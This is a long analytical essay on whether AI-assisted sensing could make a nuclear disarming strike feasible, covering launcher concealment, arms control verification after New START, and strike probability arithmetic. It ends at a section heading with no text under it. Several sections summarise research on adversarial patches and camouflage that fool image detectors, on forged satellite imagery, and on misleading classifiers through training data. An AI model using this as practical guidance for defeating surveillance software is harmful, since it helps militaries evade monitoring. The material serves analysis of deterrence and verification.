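*A deceiver may be unable to tell whether the deception worked.* In the 1944 deception about where the Allies would land in France, British planners could check from decoded German messages whether the Germans believed them. A state hiding its launchers may have no such source. It might think an observer gives each object a 10 per cent chance of being real, when a sensor it doesn't know about has raised the figure for the real launcher to 92 per cent. The observer would have good reason to keep that sensor secret. Geist and Blumenthal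 accept this difficulty and quote the strategist Paul Bracken, who said it is hard to prove that deception "will really work".

According to Lin, the hider knows its own forces better than the attacker does and can test countermeasures against simulated attacks, while the attacker must plan without knowing what those countermeasures will be. However, the simulations can include only sensors the hider knows about. The hider's advantage is therefore largest against familiar methods such as satellite radar, and smallest against a secret sensor or a spy.

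RAND's more recent work is consistent with Geist's general view. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) compares AI's effects on hiding and finding, and recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI in deception.

### Patterns that confuse image software

Researchers have tested in detail one kind of deception, printed patterns that make a detector miss the vehicle underneath. Software designs a pattern by repeatedly adjusting its colours to lower the detector's score. This is easiest in a *white-box* attack, where the designer has full knowledge of the detector. In a *black-box* attack, the designer lacks that knowledge and has to develop the pattern on a substitute model, hoping that it *transfers*, meaning that it also works on the real detector.

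Zhang and colleagues first measured how much knowing a classifier helps to fool it. They trained one to recognise small everyday pictures with 73 per cent accuracy, then altered the pictures digitally. Accuracy fell to 8 per cent when they used full knowledge of the classifier and to 18 per cent when they used a substitute classifier, so secrecy gave little protection. But they could alter the pictures directly, which a hider normally can't do to a rival's satellite images.

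Zhang and colleagues then ran a physical test in which a drone filmed a Jeep from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres), with and without printed patterns. They had full knowledge of the three detectors. Inserting the patterns digitally cut detection almost to zero. The printed versions disrupted the software at low altitude but stopped working above roughly 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could no longer resolve the design. The researchers concluded that hiding something from a distant sensor might take a pattern the size of a football field.

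They also calculated that even if a pattern fooled the software in 99 per cent of video frames, the software would still identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. This overstates the observer's chances, because consecutive frames look almost the same, so the software's errors in them are correlated.

More recent results are better for the hider in some respects. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested a detector on aerial images of cars. Its accuracy fell from 56 to 6 per cent when they digitally added a pattern to the roofs. A random pattern of the same size lowered it to 20 per cent, so much of the drop came from covering the roof. They then printed the patterns and filmed three cars from heights of about 40 and 60 metres. The detector's average confidence fell to between 20 and 75 per cent of its normal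 level, depending mainly on the pattern's position, the light and the setting.

Lowering a detector's confidence score hides a car only if the score falls below the alert threshold. Woo and Lee also designed their patterns with full knowledge of the one detector they tested, an older model called YOLOv3, so their results don't show whether the patterns would work on another.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, tested transfer directly. They designed patterns using two known models and tried them in 13 conditions, most of which involved other models. They compared each pattern with a control of the same size to separate the effect of the design from that of covering part of the vehicle. The patterns improved the success rate over the controls by at most 2.6 percentage points against detectors and 12 points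 against programs that label every pixel of an image. A test with printed patterns found no transfer, but it was too small to rule out a success rate of up to 13 per cent.

A test on boats had similarly modest results. In *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), patterns on the hull made two known detectors miss 18 and 23 per cent of the boats they otherwise detected. The rate was at most 16.7 per cent against unknown detectors. Each figure comes from fewer than 40 images, so the difference means little. No pattern made the software label a hostile boat as harmless. A boat that the camera missed would still appear on radar, and the mismatch could alert the operators.

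Other researchers report more success. *VFACamou* (2026) reports that its clothing camouflage significantly reduced the detection of people from drones across eight detectors. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) describes vehicle camouflage that was designed to fool several detection models at once and reportedly deceived detectors consistently in physical tests. Full-vehicle camouflage may also work better when viewed from above. In simulations for *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), detectors did worse from higher angles because the tyres and other uncovered parts were out of view.

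These results concern drones and low-flying aircraft. In the images Shrestha and colleagues used, one pixel covered 5.6 centimetres, so a pattern 2 metres wide was about 36 pixels across. In a commercial satellite image at 50-centimetre resolution, the same pattern would be four pixels across, and most of the design would disappear. A pattern covering a 20-metre launcher would be 40 pixels long but only about six wide. Ordinary netting is probably a better choice, because it hides the launcher from people as well, and the crew doesn't need to know what software the observer uses.

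Radar requires different methods. Zhang and colleagues simulated metal reflectors on military vehicles, which create bright spots in a radar image. The reflectors reduced a detector's accuracy from 57 to 32 per cent, but it recovered to 56 per cent after the detector was retrained on images with reflectors. The reflectors also draw attention to the vehicles, so they would be more useful on decoys, which the study did not test.

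Deception methods aimed at a particular model are generally vulnerable to retraining. An observer who discovers the deception can often correct the software quickly, while the hider has to repaint its vehicles. But an observer planning a disarming strike might not discover the deception until after the strike, when a launcher has survived.

### Forged images and corrupted software

A deceiver can also falsify the image instead of altering the launcher. In 2021 Zhao and colleagues showed in *Deep fake geography?* that a generative adversarial network could produce realistic satellite images of places that don't exist. They took the street layout of a neighbourhood in Tacoma, Washington, and generated images that made it look like Seattle or Beijing. They also trained software to recognise the fakes from differences in colour, texture and fine detail.

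Detection software is useful against fakes from a known generator but gives less assurance against those from a new one, because it has learned the traces that particular fakes leave.

A forger who has made a convincing image still has to get it to the target. A state usually receives images from its own satellites over protected links, so the forger would have to break into the satellite, the link or the ground computers. Zhang and colleagues note that an intruder with this access could also launch more destructive attacks. The intruder might still prefer a small falsification, because the owner would notice if a computer stopped working. Governments that rely on commercial images, and journalists who find them online, are easier targets.

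An observer's software can also learn something false without any break-in. Suppose a missile brigade always shows a particular marking on its launchers when satellites pass over its exercises. A classifier trained on these images may rely on the marking. If the crews remove it in a crisis, the classifier could miss launchers it had always found in tests. The observer can reduce this risk by training on images from many sources and times, but may not have such images.

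### Decoys and tyres in war

The hunt for Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 provides the best evidence on launchers. Allied aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. After the war, the *Gulf War Air Power Survey Summary Report* (Keaney and Cohen, 1993), a study for the US Air Force, concluded that most of these targets, and perhaps all of them, had been decoys, tanker trucks or other objects that looked like launchers on the sensors. The decoys wasted attacks and gave commanders a false idea of how well the hunt was going.

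Most of the public evidence on decoys in Ukraine comes from officials. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that Ukraine had built wooden replicas of the American HIMARS rocket launcher. A senior Ukrainian official claimed that the replicas had drawn at least 10 Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. A US diplomat told the newspaper that Russia had claimed to have destroyed more HIMARS than the United States had sent. Successful decoys could explain that claim, but so could propaganda or honest mistakes about real strikes. Neither official's statement measures how often Russian operators mistook a replica for a launcher.

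The tyres on Russian aircraft are an even less certain case. In 2023, satellite images showed car tyres spread over the wings of strategic bombers at Engels air base. Observers suggested they might protect the aircraft from drones. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of the US military's Central Command, said the tyres made it harder for computer vision to recognise an aircraft. This is plausible, because a layer of tyres breaks up the outline of a wing, but it rests on an official's statement rather than a measured effect.

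Ukraine's drone attack in June 2025 did not show whether tyres on a bomber's wings would confuse software working on its own. Videos show drones hitting bombers that had tyres on their wings, but Ukraine says that people flew the drones unless the signal failed, and a person looking through a drone's camera would still recognise a bomber.

### Fabricating a threat

The same methods can make a force look larger than it is. A state with 20 launchers might use decoys and false radio traffic to appear to have 100. If its rival believes this, the deception could strengthen deterrence, but it could also lead the rival to build more weapons. In a crisis, false convoys leaving a garrison could look like preparations for an attack.

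Concealment is just as ambiguous, because a state may hide its launchers either to protect them from a first strike or to prepare one unnoticed. Geist and Blumenthal acknowledge that deception can help attackers as well as defenders, and they expect it to make the world "more jittery". Even a state that truthfully shows a rival an empty base may not be believed, because the rival will suspect the scene was staged. This is one reason arms control treaties have banned deliberate concealment from satellites. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, contrasts Geist's view that the fog of war could preserve nuclear deterrence with fears of a disarming strike. She doubts AI will have a uniform effect, and notes that deterrence is more likely to fail when governments are uncertain or misread each other.

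Forged evidence of an attack would be the most dangerous kind of deception. Suppose a government thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attack is under way. Its warning system would report 90 per cent of real attacks and has a 0.9 per cent chance of giving a false alarm when there is no attack. A report is therefore 100 times more likely if there is an attack than if there isn't, and it raises the probability of an attack to about 9 per cent. Now suppose there is also a 9 per cent chance that someone has forged a report when there is no attack. A report is then only about 9 times more likely if there is an attack, and it raises the probability to only about 0.9 per cent.

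A government that didn't know about the forgery would overestimate the danger by a factor of ten. If it knew, it would be less likely to act on a false report, but it would also give a real report as little weight as a false one.

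## Verification: when states agree to be watched

A state that signs an arms control treaty agrees to limit its weapons and to give up some of the concealment that protects them. In return, it can check on its rival. Verification is much easier than hunting for targets, because the observer mainly needs to know how many weapons exist, and the observed state can help.

### Counting launchers without following them

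Article VI of START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, required both sides to base mobile launchers in *restricted areas* of at most 5 square kilometres, with no more than ten launchers in each. Crews could drive and hide in a surrounding *deployment area* of up to 125,000 square kilometres. A weapon with the 4-kilometre lethal radius used in the earlier illustrations covers about 50 square kilometres, so an attacker would need about 2,500 of them to cover one deployment area. An attacker can therefore know that a base has ten launchers without knowing where they will be next week.

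The treaty also let each side ask the other, a limited number of times a year, to put the launchers at one base on *open display*. Crews then had to open the shelter roofs and park the launchers halfway out or alongside, so that satellites could count them.

Since the SALT I agreements of 1972, each side had promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means, such as satellites, and not to use deliberate concealment that would impede verification. START I made an exception for cover and concealment at missile bases and in deployment areas. A crew could park a launcher under netting in a forest, but could not hide it when the treaty required an open display.

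If a satellite photographs 30 launchers at one base on Monday and 30 at another on Friday, there could be 60 launchers or the same 30 counted twice. Morić and Korda (2025) suggest painting a unique code on each launcher in *Inspections without Inspectors*, a Federation of American Scientists proposal. If software can only read characters at least about seven pixels high, the characters would have to be roughly 2 metres tall for a commercial satellite with 30-centimetre resolution.

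The false alarms that overwhelm a nationwide search matter much less at a declared base. If 10 of the 12 large vehicles there are launchers, and a classifier has a recall of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, more than 99 per cent of the launchers it reports will be real, because most of the vehicles it examines are launchers.

The historical record is encouraging. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest verification systems, including those of START I and New START. These systems detected the few known attempts at serious violations, but the record would not include violations that nobody discovered.

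### What has applied since New START expired

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its verification measures stopped working long before the limits expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped the required data exchanges, but said it would respect the limits.

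In January 2025 the US State Department still had "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the New START limits. Morić and Korda cite this as evidence that remote monitoring can detect significant violations at least two years after the last inspection. The last inspection was actually almost five years earlier, which strengthens their argument, but Russia had supplied official data for much of that time. The assessment also doesn't rule out smaller violations.

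The treaty ended on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Donald Trump did not accept. Thomas DiNanno, the US official responsible for arms control, said an extension would not have been beneficial even if it had been legally possible, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). There were reports of talks about observing the limits informally for six months. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said he could hardly imagine an informal extension, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

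No treaty now caps the two countries' strategic forces, and New START's bans on interference and concealment have lapsed too. Until at least late 2025, the two governments still notified each other of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement.

Talks on a replacement had not begun by late September 2026, when Peskov said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, but Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual demand that America and Russia make deep cuts before it would negotiate (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). That omission may be a small opening, but for now each country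 relies on what its own satellites and spies can find.

### Choosing which sites to check

A verifier doesn't have to check everything. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 50 declared sites, 5 of them in violation, and inspectors visit 10 at random. The first site they visit has a 45 in 50 chance of being clean. If it is, the second has a 44 in 49 chance, and so on. The chance that all ten are clean is

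(45/50) × (44/49) × … × (36/41) ≈ 0.31,

so the inspectors have about a 69 per cent chance of visiting at least one violating site. If they choose ten sites afresh the next year, the chance over both years rises to about 90 per cent.

Inspections work less well against small violations. If only one site is violating the agreement, ten visits have a 20 per cent chance of including it. The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every violation at the sites they visit. If they miss one in five, the 69 per cent falls to about 59 per cent.

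A sample of sites is far less useful to an attacker than to an inspector. An attacker that knew exactly where the weapons were at 10 of 50 sites could still face retaliation from the other 40. But a treaty violator may have to abandon its plans if inspectors find even one illegal site.

AI could help inspectors choose sites by ranking them on recent construction, unusual traffic or inconsistencies in official data. Suppose software flags 20 of the 50 sites, and these include four of the five violations. If inspectors make all ten visits to flagged sites, the chance of finding at least one violation rises to 96 per cent. But a government that knows which signs the software uses could move all its violations to the 30 unflagged sites.

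| How inspectors choose ten sites | Four of the five violations are at flagged sites | All five are at unflagged sites |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 69% | 69% |
| All from the 20 flagged sites | 96% | 0% |
| Six flagged, four unflagged | 82% | 54% |

If inspectors fear that the other side has worked out how their software chooses sites, they should keep some visits random. Random visits give up some of the software's benefit when its choices are right, but they mean that any site could be inspected.

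Software can also detect changes by aligning two radar images of the same place and marking where the reflections differ. Morić and Korda show this at Dyagilevo, a Russian air base, where an algorithm detected which aircraft had moved between satellite passes. An algorithm could also count the aircraft and sort them by type. Morić and Korda suggest that similar methods could reveal traffic around warhead storage sites.

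A third use is checking declarations. If a government declares nine launchers at a base and software repeatedly counts twelve, the extra three may be launchers visiting from another base, training vehicles or decoys. A treaty normally gives the observer a way to ask about the discrepancy. New START had a commission for such questions, and Morić and Korda want any successor agreement to have one.

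### Why a score is weak evidence of cheating

If violations are rare, most sites that software flags may be compliant, just as most alerts in a wide search for launchers are false. A high score therefore justifies looking again or asking for an explanation, but it is weak grounds for accusing a government of breaking a treaty.

Even a much more reliable score would be hard to use in a public accusation. The accused government couldn't check it without the software and its training data, which the accuser would probably want to keep secret. Other governments would have to trust the accuser.

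A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that trained experts can independently validate such physical measurements. But they argue that methods for explaining what happens inside a neural network cannot yet provide conclusive evidence that AI experts would universally accept.

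This is a strong objection to using the score as evidence, but not to using AI at all. Software can lead an analyst to an image of an undeclared launcher, which the government can then show to others. Commercial images are especially useful because a government can publish them without revealing how good its secret satellites are. It may still have to prove that the image is not a forgery, for example by having another company photograph the same place.

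### Verification without inspectors

Morić and Korda want to rely on satellites because they think Russia is unlikely to accept regular inspections soon. Under their proposal, the United States and Russia would keep New START's limits, resume exchanging data and promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. The two countries could do this through a political arrangement instead of a treaty, which would avoid ratification and make it easier for China and others to join.

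The main innovation is what the proposal calls *cooperative technical means*, steps a country takes to make its weapons easier for others to observe. The inspecting side would choose a silo and a time, and the other side would open the lid as a satellite passed overhead. Submarines in port would open their missile hatches. The inspected side could cover sensitive parts that the agreement doesn't limit.

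Current commercial satellite images may not be sharp enough to show what is inside a submarine's open missile tubes. In one 30-centimetre image, Morić and Korda could not tell whether the five bumps inside the tubes were missile canisters or protective water seals. Government satellites can take sharper images. A classified picture that Trump posted online in 2019 revealed that American ones could achieve a resolution of at least 10 centimetres. But a government that relied on such satellites might have to reveal secret images to prove a violation, which commercial images would avoid.

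Warheads are the hardest part to verify. The Arms Control Association's *Deter and Downsize* explains that under New START, each side reported how many warheads were actually on its missiles, and inspectors could check. As a substitute for inspections, Morić and Korda suggest either assigning a fixed number of warheads to every missile of a given type or exposing the warheads to a satellite. The satellite images would show the maximum number of warheads on a missile, but not whether each object was a real warhead or a decoy.

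A counting rule makes verification easy by assigning each missile a fixed number of warheads, regardless of how many it actually carries. Suppose the rule assigns four warheads to each of 100 missiles that can carry eight. The official total is 400 even if the country secretly loads 800. This undercount matters because loading extra warheads onto existing missiles is the fastest way to enlarge either arsenal, and Morić and Korda themselves warn that the two countries could double their deployed warheads within a few years.

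They claim that full cooperation could provide as much transparency as New START, but concede that their system would at first be less likely to detect violations than one with inspections. The concession is more convincing. Satellites can probably verify the number of silos, submarines and bombers, and do reasonably well with launchers if crews cooperate, but they can't replace an inspector who looks at the warheads. The proposal is still better than the present lack of any limits, and Baker found that the strongest verification systems all grew out of weaker ones.

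### Nuclear safeguards and test monitoring

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses AI to help check that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian facilities to weapons. Its inspectors measure the material and use cameras and seals to monitor it between visits. According to Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, the agency is applying machine learning to inspections and remote monitoring, as well as *digital twins*, computer models of a facility whose predictions analysts can compare with real readings. Automated analysis of images and video can flag anomalies for people to review.

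Such software is well suited to a camera in a reactor hall, which films the same room for years and records mostly routine activity. Detecting secret facilities is harder, and better video analysis would not have prevented the agency's past failures to do so. Baker notes that its older inspection system repeatedly missed such facilities because its designers had focused on declared ones.

The organisation preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty collects data from a worldwide network of about 300 stations. Allison and Herzog report that it uses machine learning to distinguish earthquakes from nuclear tests. An underground explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while an earthquake involves rock sliding along a fault, so they tend to produce different seismic waves. The network also detects sound in the air and the ocean and samples the air for radioactive particles and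 gases.

This use of AI largely avoids the problem of unexplained scores. Earthquakes provide plenty of training data, and scientists in other countries can check an unusual event with their own seismometers. Radioactive gas traced to the same place would be strong independent evidence of a test. Allison and Herzog do not say how much either organisation's AI has improved its results.

### A model of secret weapons programmes

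Allison and Herzog also built a mathematical model of whether AI will help countries hide new nuclear weapons programmes more than it helps others detect them. They represent the ability to hide as *P* and the ability to detect as *D*, both in arbitrary points. The difference between them is the *Relative Advantage Index*:

RAI(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*).

*P* starts at 20 and follows an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120:

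*P*(*t*) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−*gt*)).

The growth rate *g* depends on the AI scenario. *D* starts at 50 and rises in steps, by 5 points in year 3 and by 4 in year 7, because governments tend to improve detection after crises. A large investment, which the article calls a "moonshot", instead adds 12 points in year 1 and 10 points in each of years 3 and 6.

The chance of detecting an attempt is given by the article's equation 5:

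Pr(detection) = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(*κ* × RAI)),

where *κ* is 0.4, or 0.6 with the large investment. When the detectors are ten points ahead, they detect about 98 per cent of attempts at *κ* = 0.4. When they are ten points behind, they detect about 12 per cent. The chance never falls below 10 per cent.

Finally, the model assumes 0.05 attempts a year worldwide, based on about ten technically capable countries that each have a 0.5 per cent annual chance of trying. The expected number of undetected attempts over ten years is

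*R*(10) = ∫₀¹⁰ 0.05 × [1 − Pr(detection)] d*t*.

The results are below, with the year in which *P* overtakes *D* according to these equations.

| Scenario | *g* | Overtaken, normal upgrades | Undetected attempts | Overtaken, large investment | Undetected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 0.23 | year 6.3 | 0.17 | year 10.3 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive AI | 0.33 | year 4.4 | 0.26 | year 7.2 | 0.13 |
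| Transformative AI | 1.19 | year 1.1 | 0.40 | year 1.4 | 0.39 |

An expected 0.40 attempts means about a 33 per cent chance of at least one. Nearly all the differences in the table come from the overtaking year. Once hiders are clearly ahead, each year adds about 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 expected undetected attempts, which over 8.9 years in the transformative scenario comes to 0.40. The large investment barely changes this result because it delays overtaking by only about four months in that scenario.

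Allison and Herzog also ran versions in which more countries try once hiding becomes easier, with attempts rising to up to four times the original rate. This raises the transformative result from 0.40 to 1.44, or to 0.90 with the large investment.

Equation 2 in the article, a simpler version of the detection formula, has the opposite sign in the exponent from equation 5. Equation 2 therefore implies that detection becomes less likely as the detectors gain an advantage. It would also reverse the order of the three results under normal upgrades, making them roughly 0.3, 0.2 and 0.05. Equation 5 matches both the explanation in the text and the published results, so equation 2 is probably a misprint.

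The article also describes the overtaking time in the limited scenario with large investment as infinite. But hiding ability has a ceiling of 120 and detection stops at 82, so *P* must eventually overtake *D*. Solving

120 / (1 + 5e^(−0.23*t*)) = 82

gives *t* ≈ 10.3 years, just after the simulation ends. The detectors do stay ahead for the decade, as the article says. But without further upgrades, the expected number of undetected attempts would reach about 0.2 by year 15. The near-zero result therefore depends on stopping the clock at ten years.

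One of the sensitivity results is wrong too. The article says that raising the minimum detection chance from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest AI scenarios. In equation 5, the undetected share falls from at most 90 per cent to at most 85 per cent, so the risk falls by only about 6 per cent.

The inputs are a bigger limitation than these errors. No measurement supports setting hiding ability at 20 points or detection at 50, and Allison and Herzog call the index a heuristic, not a prediction. They support the rate of attempts partly by counting secret programmes that were discovered, which leaves out any that stayed secret. The model is still useful for showing why early investment in detection could matter.

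It also doesn't show whether deployed missiles would survive an attack. The model covers whether anyone will discover that a country is secretly building a bomb. A rival facing a deployed force already knows the weapons exist and needs to know where they are now. A 90 per cent detection rate would be a success for safeguards but not enough for a disarming strike. Points on this index don't correspond to kilometres of uncertainty about a launcher's position or decibels of submarine noise.

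### When reassurance helps an attacker

*The Space-Nuclear Nexus and the U.S. Private Sector* (Ayala Arboleda, 2026) notes that surveillance satellites also help to select targets. A government that shows its launchers to a treaty partner therefore has to consider how the partner could use the pictures in a war.

*Delay* in reporting positions is the simplest protection for a mobile force. Suppose crews drive for two hours a day at 50 kilometres an hour. A launcher whose reported position is a day old could be anywhere within 100 kilometres of it, an area 625 times the lethal area of one weapon in the earlier illustration. The launcher count is just as useful after the delay. But a delay does nothing for silos, and years of old positions could reveal where a missile brigade prefers to hide.

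States can also exchange *coarser data*, such as the number of launchers at each base instead of their coordinates. Patton and Glaser (2019), in *Deferred verification*, describe a proposal that goes much further. A country would divide its nuclear programme into an open part, which inspectors could visit, and a closed part, which would contain the weapons and have essentially no inspections. It would declare very accurately the total amount of weapons-usable material in the closed part. This protects the weapons' locations well but requires a great deal of trust in the declared total.

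Sampling limits how much of the force is exposed at once. If a country has ten equal bases and displays the launchers at one of them, the other nine-tenths of the force can stay hidden. The partner should choose the base, because otherwise the country could prepare a compliant one for display.

With *shared tools*, both governments would run the same software on the same commercial images, so that each could reproduce the other's findings. But a country planning to cheat could test its camouflage against the software in advance. Governments could keep private software for deciding where to look and use the shared version when they raise a concern.

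These measures don't restrict what a country collects with its own satellites. They only keep the treaty from helping an attacker, and a badly chosen rule could still help one. Under Morić and Korda's proposal, a country with an underground submarine base would have to notify the others and expose a submarine to satellites before sending it to sea. This would help the others count its submarines, but it would also tell a foreign navy when to have an attack submarine waiting outside the port. Displaying the submarine after it returned from patrol would allow the same count without announcing its departure.

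## Whether better detection adds up to a disarming strike

A state that could find most of a rival's weapons would still be some way from being able to disarm it. Spelled out, the argument that AI makes a disarming strike possible has six premises:

1. AI finds nearly all the weapons that could retaliate.
2. The attacker keeps them all located at the same time.
3. The attacker's weapons arrive before the targets move or fire.
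4. The defender's warning and command systems do not let it retaliate.
5. Missile defences stop whatever the defender still manages to launch.
6. Leaders trust all of this enough to attack.

Strength in one premise can partly make up for weakness in another. Good missile defences, for example, would let an attacker miss a few launchers. But leaders would have to trust the whole combination, which nobody has ever tried.

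### The odds against 105 targets

Suppose, as an illustration, that a country has 100 mobile launchers out of garrison and five missile submarines at sea, and that an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the 105 outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying everything is

0.99¹⁰⁵ ≈ 0.35.

At 95 per cent per target, the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent, and about five targets survive on average.

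| Chance of destroying each target | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10.5 | 0.002% |
| 95% | 5.3 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 1.1 | 35% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

The chance of destroying each target is the product of the chances of success at several steps. If the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of success at each of four steps, which are locating a launcher, keeping track of it, getting a weapon there in time and destroying it on arrival, the chance of destroying that launcher is about 96 per cent. The chance of destroying all 105 targets is then about 1.5 per cent.

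The defender's odds look worse in peacetime. In the longer of his two essays, pimpale (Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation) argues that a surprise attack would be most feasible then, because most launchers are in garrison and most submarines in port. If only three submarines were hidden, an attacker with a 95 per cent chance against each would have an 86 per cent chance of destroying all three. If the defender also kept 20 launchers on the road at all times, the attacker's chance of destroying all the launchers and submarines would fall to 31 per cent.

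Fixed targets would also be a problem for the attacker. In the earlier illustration, two warheads destroyed a silo 96 per cent of the time. At that rate, an attack on 100 loaded silos would have less than a 2 per cent chance of destroying them all.

### When many targets survive or fail together

In a real attack, the outcomes for different targets would not be independent, because the attacker would use the same satellites, software and planning data against many of them. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the attacker's system has an undetected flaw, such as a classifier that misses one kind of netting. The system destroys each target with a probability of 99.9 per cent if it works as intended, but only 50 per cent if it has the flaw.

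The average chance of destroying each target is still about 95 per cent. But the chance of destroying every target rises from 0.5 per cent to about 81 per cent, and if the flaw exists, about 52 targets survive. For the same average, correlation makes complete success more likely and failure much worse.

Shared flaws also make the attacker's confidence harder to justify. Peacetime practice can reveal a steady rate of independent errors, but it may never reveal a shared flaw, especially if the defender holds back the countermeasure that exploits it until a war.

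A single breakthrough can expose many targets. If every launcher in a force uses the same kind of radio, an attacker that learns to locate that radio can locate them all. Having several kinds of force limits this danger, because better sonar can help find submarines but not missile launchers on lorries.

### Timing, warning and command

An attacker would have to hit every target at almost the same moment, because the first explosions would warn the surviving crews. It would therefore need to track all the targets at once. As with the ten launchers in the earlier radar example, that is much harder than keeping each one in view most of the time.

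A missile can also escape destruction if the defender launches it before the attack arrives. To launch on warning, the defender has to detect the attack, inform its leaders, interpret the evidence, send a valid order and carry it out. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and weapons launched from nearby take less. Pimpale's longer essay says a serious delay at any one step could prevent the launch. It cites a 2006 estimate by Lieber and Press that Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to understand the situation and respond.

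Pimpale considers this requirement the least dependent on AI. An attacker still could not count on its target to hesitate. He quotes a 1981 Reagan administration directive that said Soviet planners should face "strong uncertainty as to how we might actually respond".

Disrupting command might delay or prevent retaliation from weapons the attacker has not found. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the American command network has more than 150 systems, and that some countries' bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to matter here, but that they might mainly buy time to attack the weapons. An attacker could not test its malware on the real network, because the attempt might look like the start of a war. The attacker would have to test it on a model of the network built from incomplete knowledge. Defenders can also use AI to find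 and fix weaknesses, and it is unclear which side will gain more.

Even killing a country's leaders might not prevent retaliation. British missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions for that case. The Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which Winter-Levy describes as designed to retaliate automatically. Pimpale says it only transferred launch authority to a bunker. Under either description, an attacker could not assume that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent a launch.

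### Can missile defences stop the rest?

The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, and Pimpale's longer essay gives each a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. Firing four at one warhead would stop it with a probability of

1 − 0.45⁴ ≈ 0.96,

if the misses are independent. The 44 interceptors could engage 11 warheads this way and would have about a 63 per cent chance of stopping them all.

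Decoys make this much harder. If each of the 11 warheads travels with ten decoys that the defence cannot tell from a warhead, the defence faces 121 objects. Firing the 44 interceptors at randomly chosen objects would stop only about two of the warheads.

Interceptors in orbit could attack a missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases any decoys. But at any given moment, most would be over the wrong part of the Earth. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, estimates that reliably stopping a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors, and that stopping a missile with a faster boost would take many times that number.

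Pimpale envisages about 100,000 such interceptors. That might be enough against launches scattered around the world, because different interceptors would be in range of each. It is less clear that it would be enough against a submarine that fires, say, 16 missiles from one place. At 1,600 interceptors per missile, stopping them all would take about 26,000. If the missiles burned fast enough to require four times as many interceptors, stopping them would take more than the whole constellation.

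Pimpale concludes that a defence against a few dozen surviving missiles is plausible after three to five years of construction, but that one against an intact arsenal probably is not. Winter-Levy is more pessimistic. He cites discussion of an American system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not a force the size of Russia's. He adds that even perfect missile defences would not stop smuggled bombs or Poseidon, Russia's long-range nuclear torpedo. Pimpale expects sonar near major ports to detect Poseidon, but smuggled bombs would remain a problem.

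### How many surviving weapons are enough?

Whether five surviving launchers would mean the strike had failed depends on how much the attacker is willing to lose. Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought. The mutual assured destruction school, which dominates academic work, holds that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons achieves little because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. The damage limitation school, which has long shaped American policy, holds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20.

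Both views have some merit. Losing two cities would be far less terrible than losing 20, but would still outweigh almost anything a government could hope to gain from attacking. Damage limitation makes more sense for a government that believes nuclear war is unavoidable.

The size of the arsenal matters because each additional hidden target lowers the chance of complete success:

| Hidden targets | Chance of destroying all, at 95% each | At 99% each |
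|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 105 | 0.5% | 35% |
| 500 | almost zero | 0.7% |

A small arsenal also leaves fewer warheads for missile defences to stop. If an attack destroys 95 per cent of 1,800 warheads, 90 survive, more than the 44 current American interceptors could stop. If the arsenal has 40 warheads, the same attack leaves two, and the interceptors would very probably stop both unless decoys confused them. A state with a small arsenal therefore has much more to fear from modest improvements in detection.

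An attacker may also have to count the weapons of its target's allies. Pimpale notes that China could not safely plan to disarm only the United States, because Britain and France are committed to defending it, although he is unsure whether they would do so.

### Why Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to last

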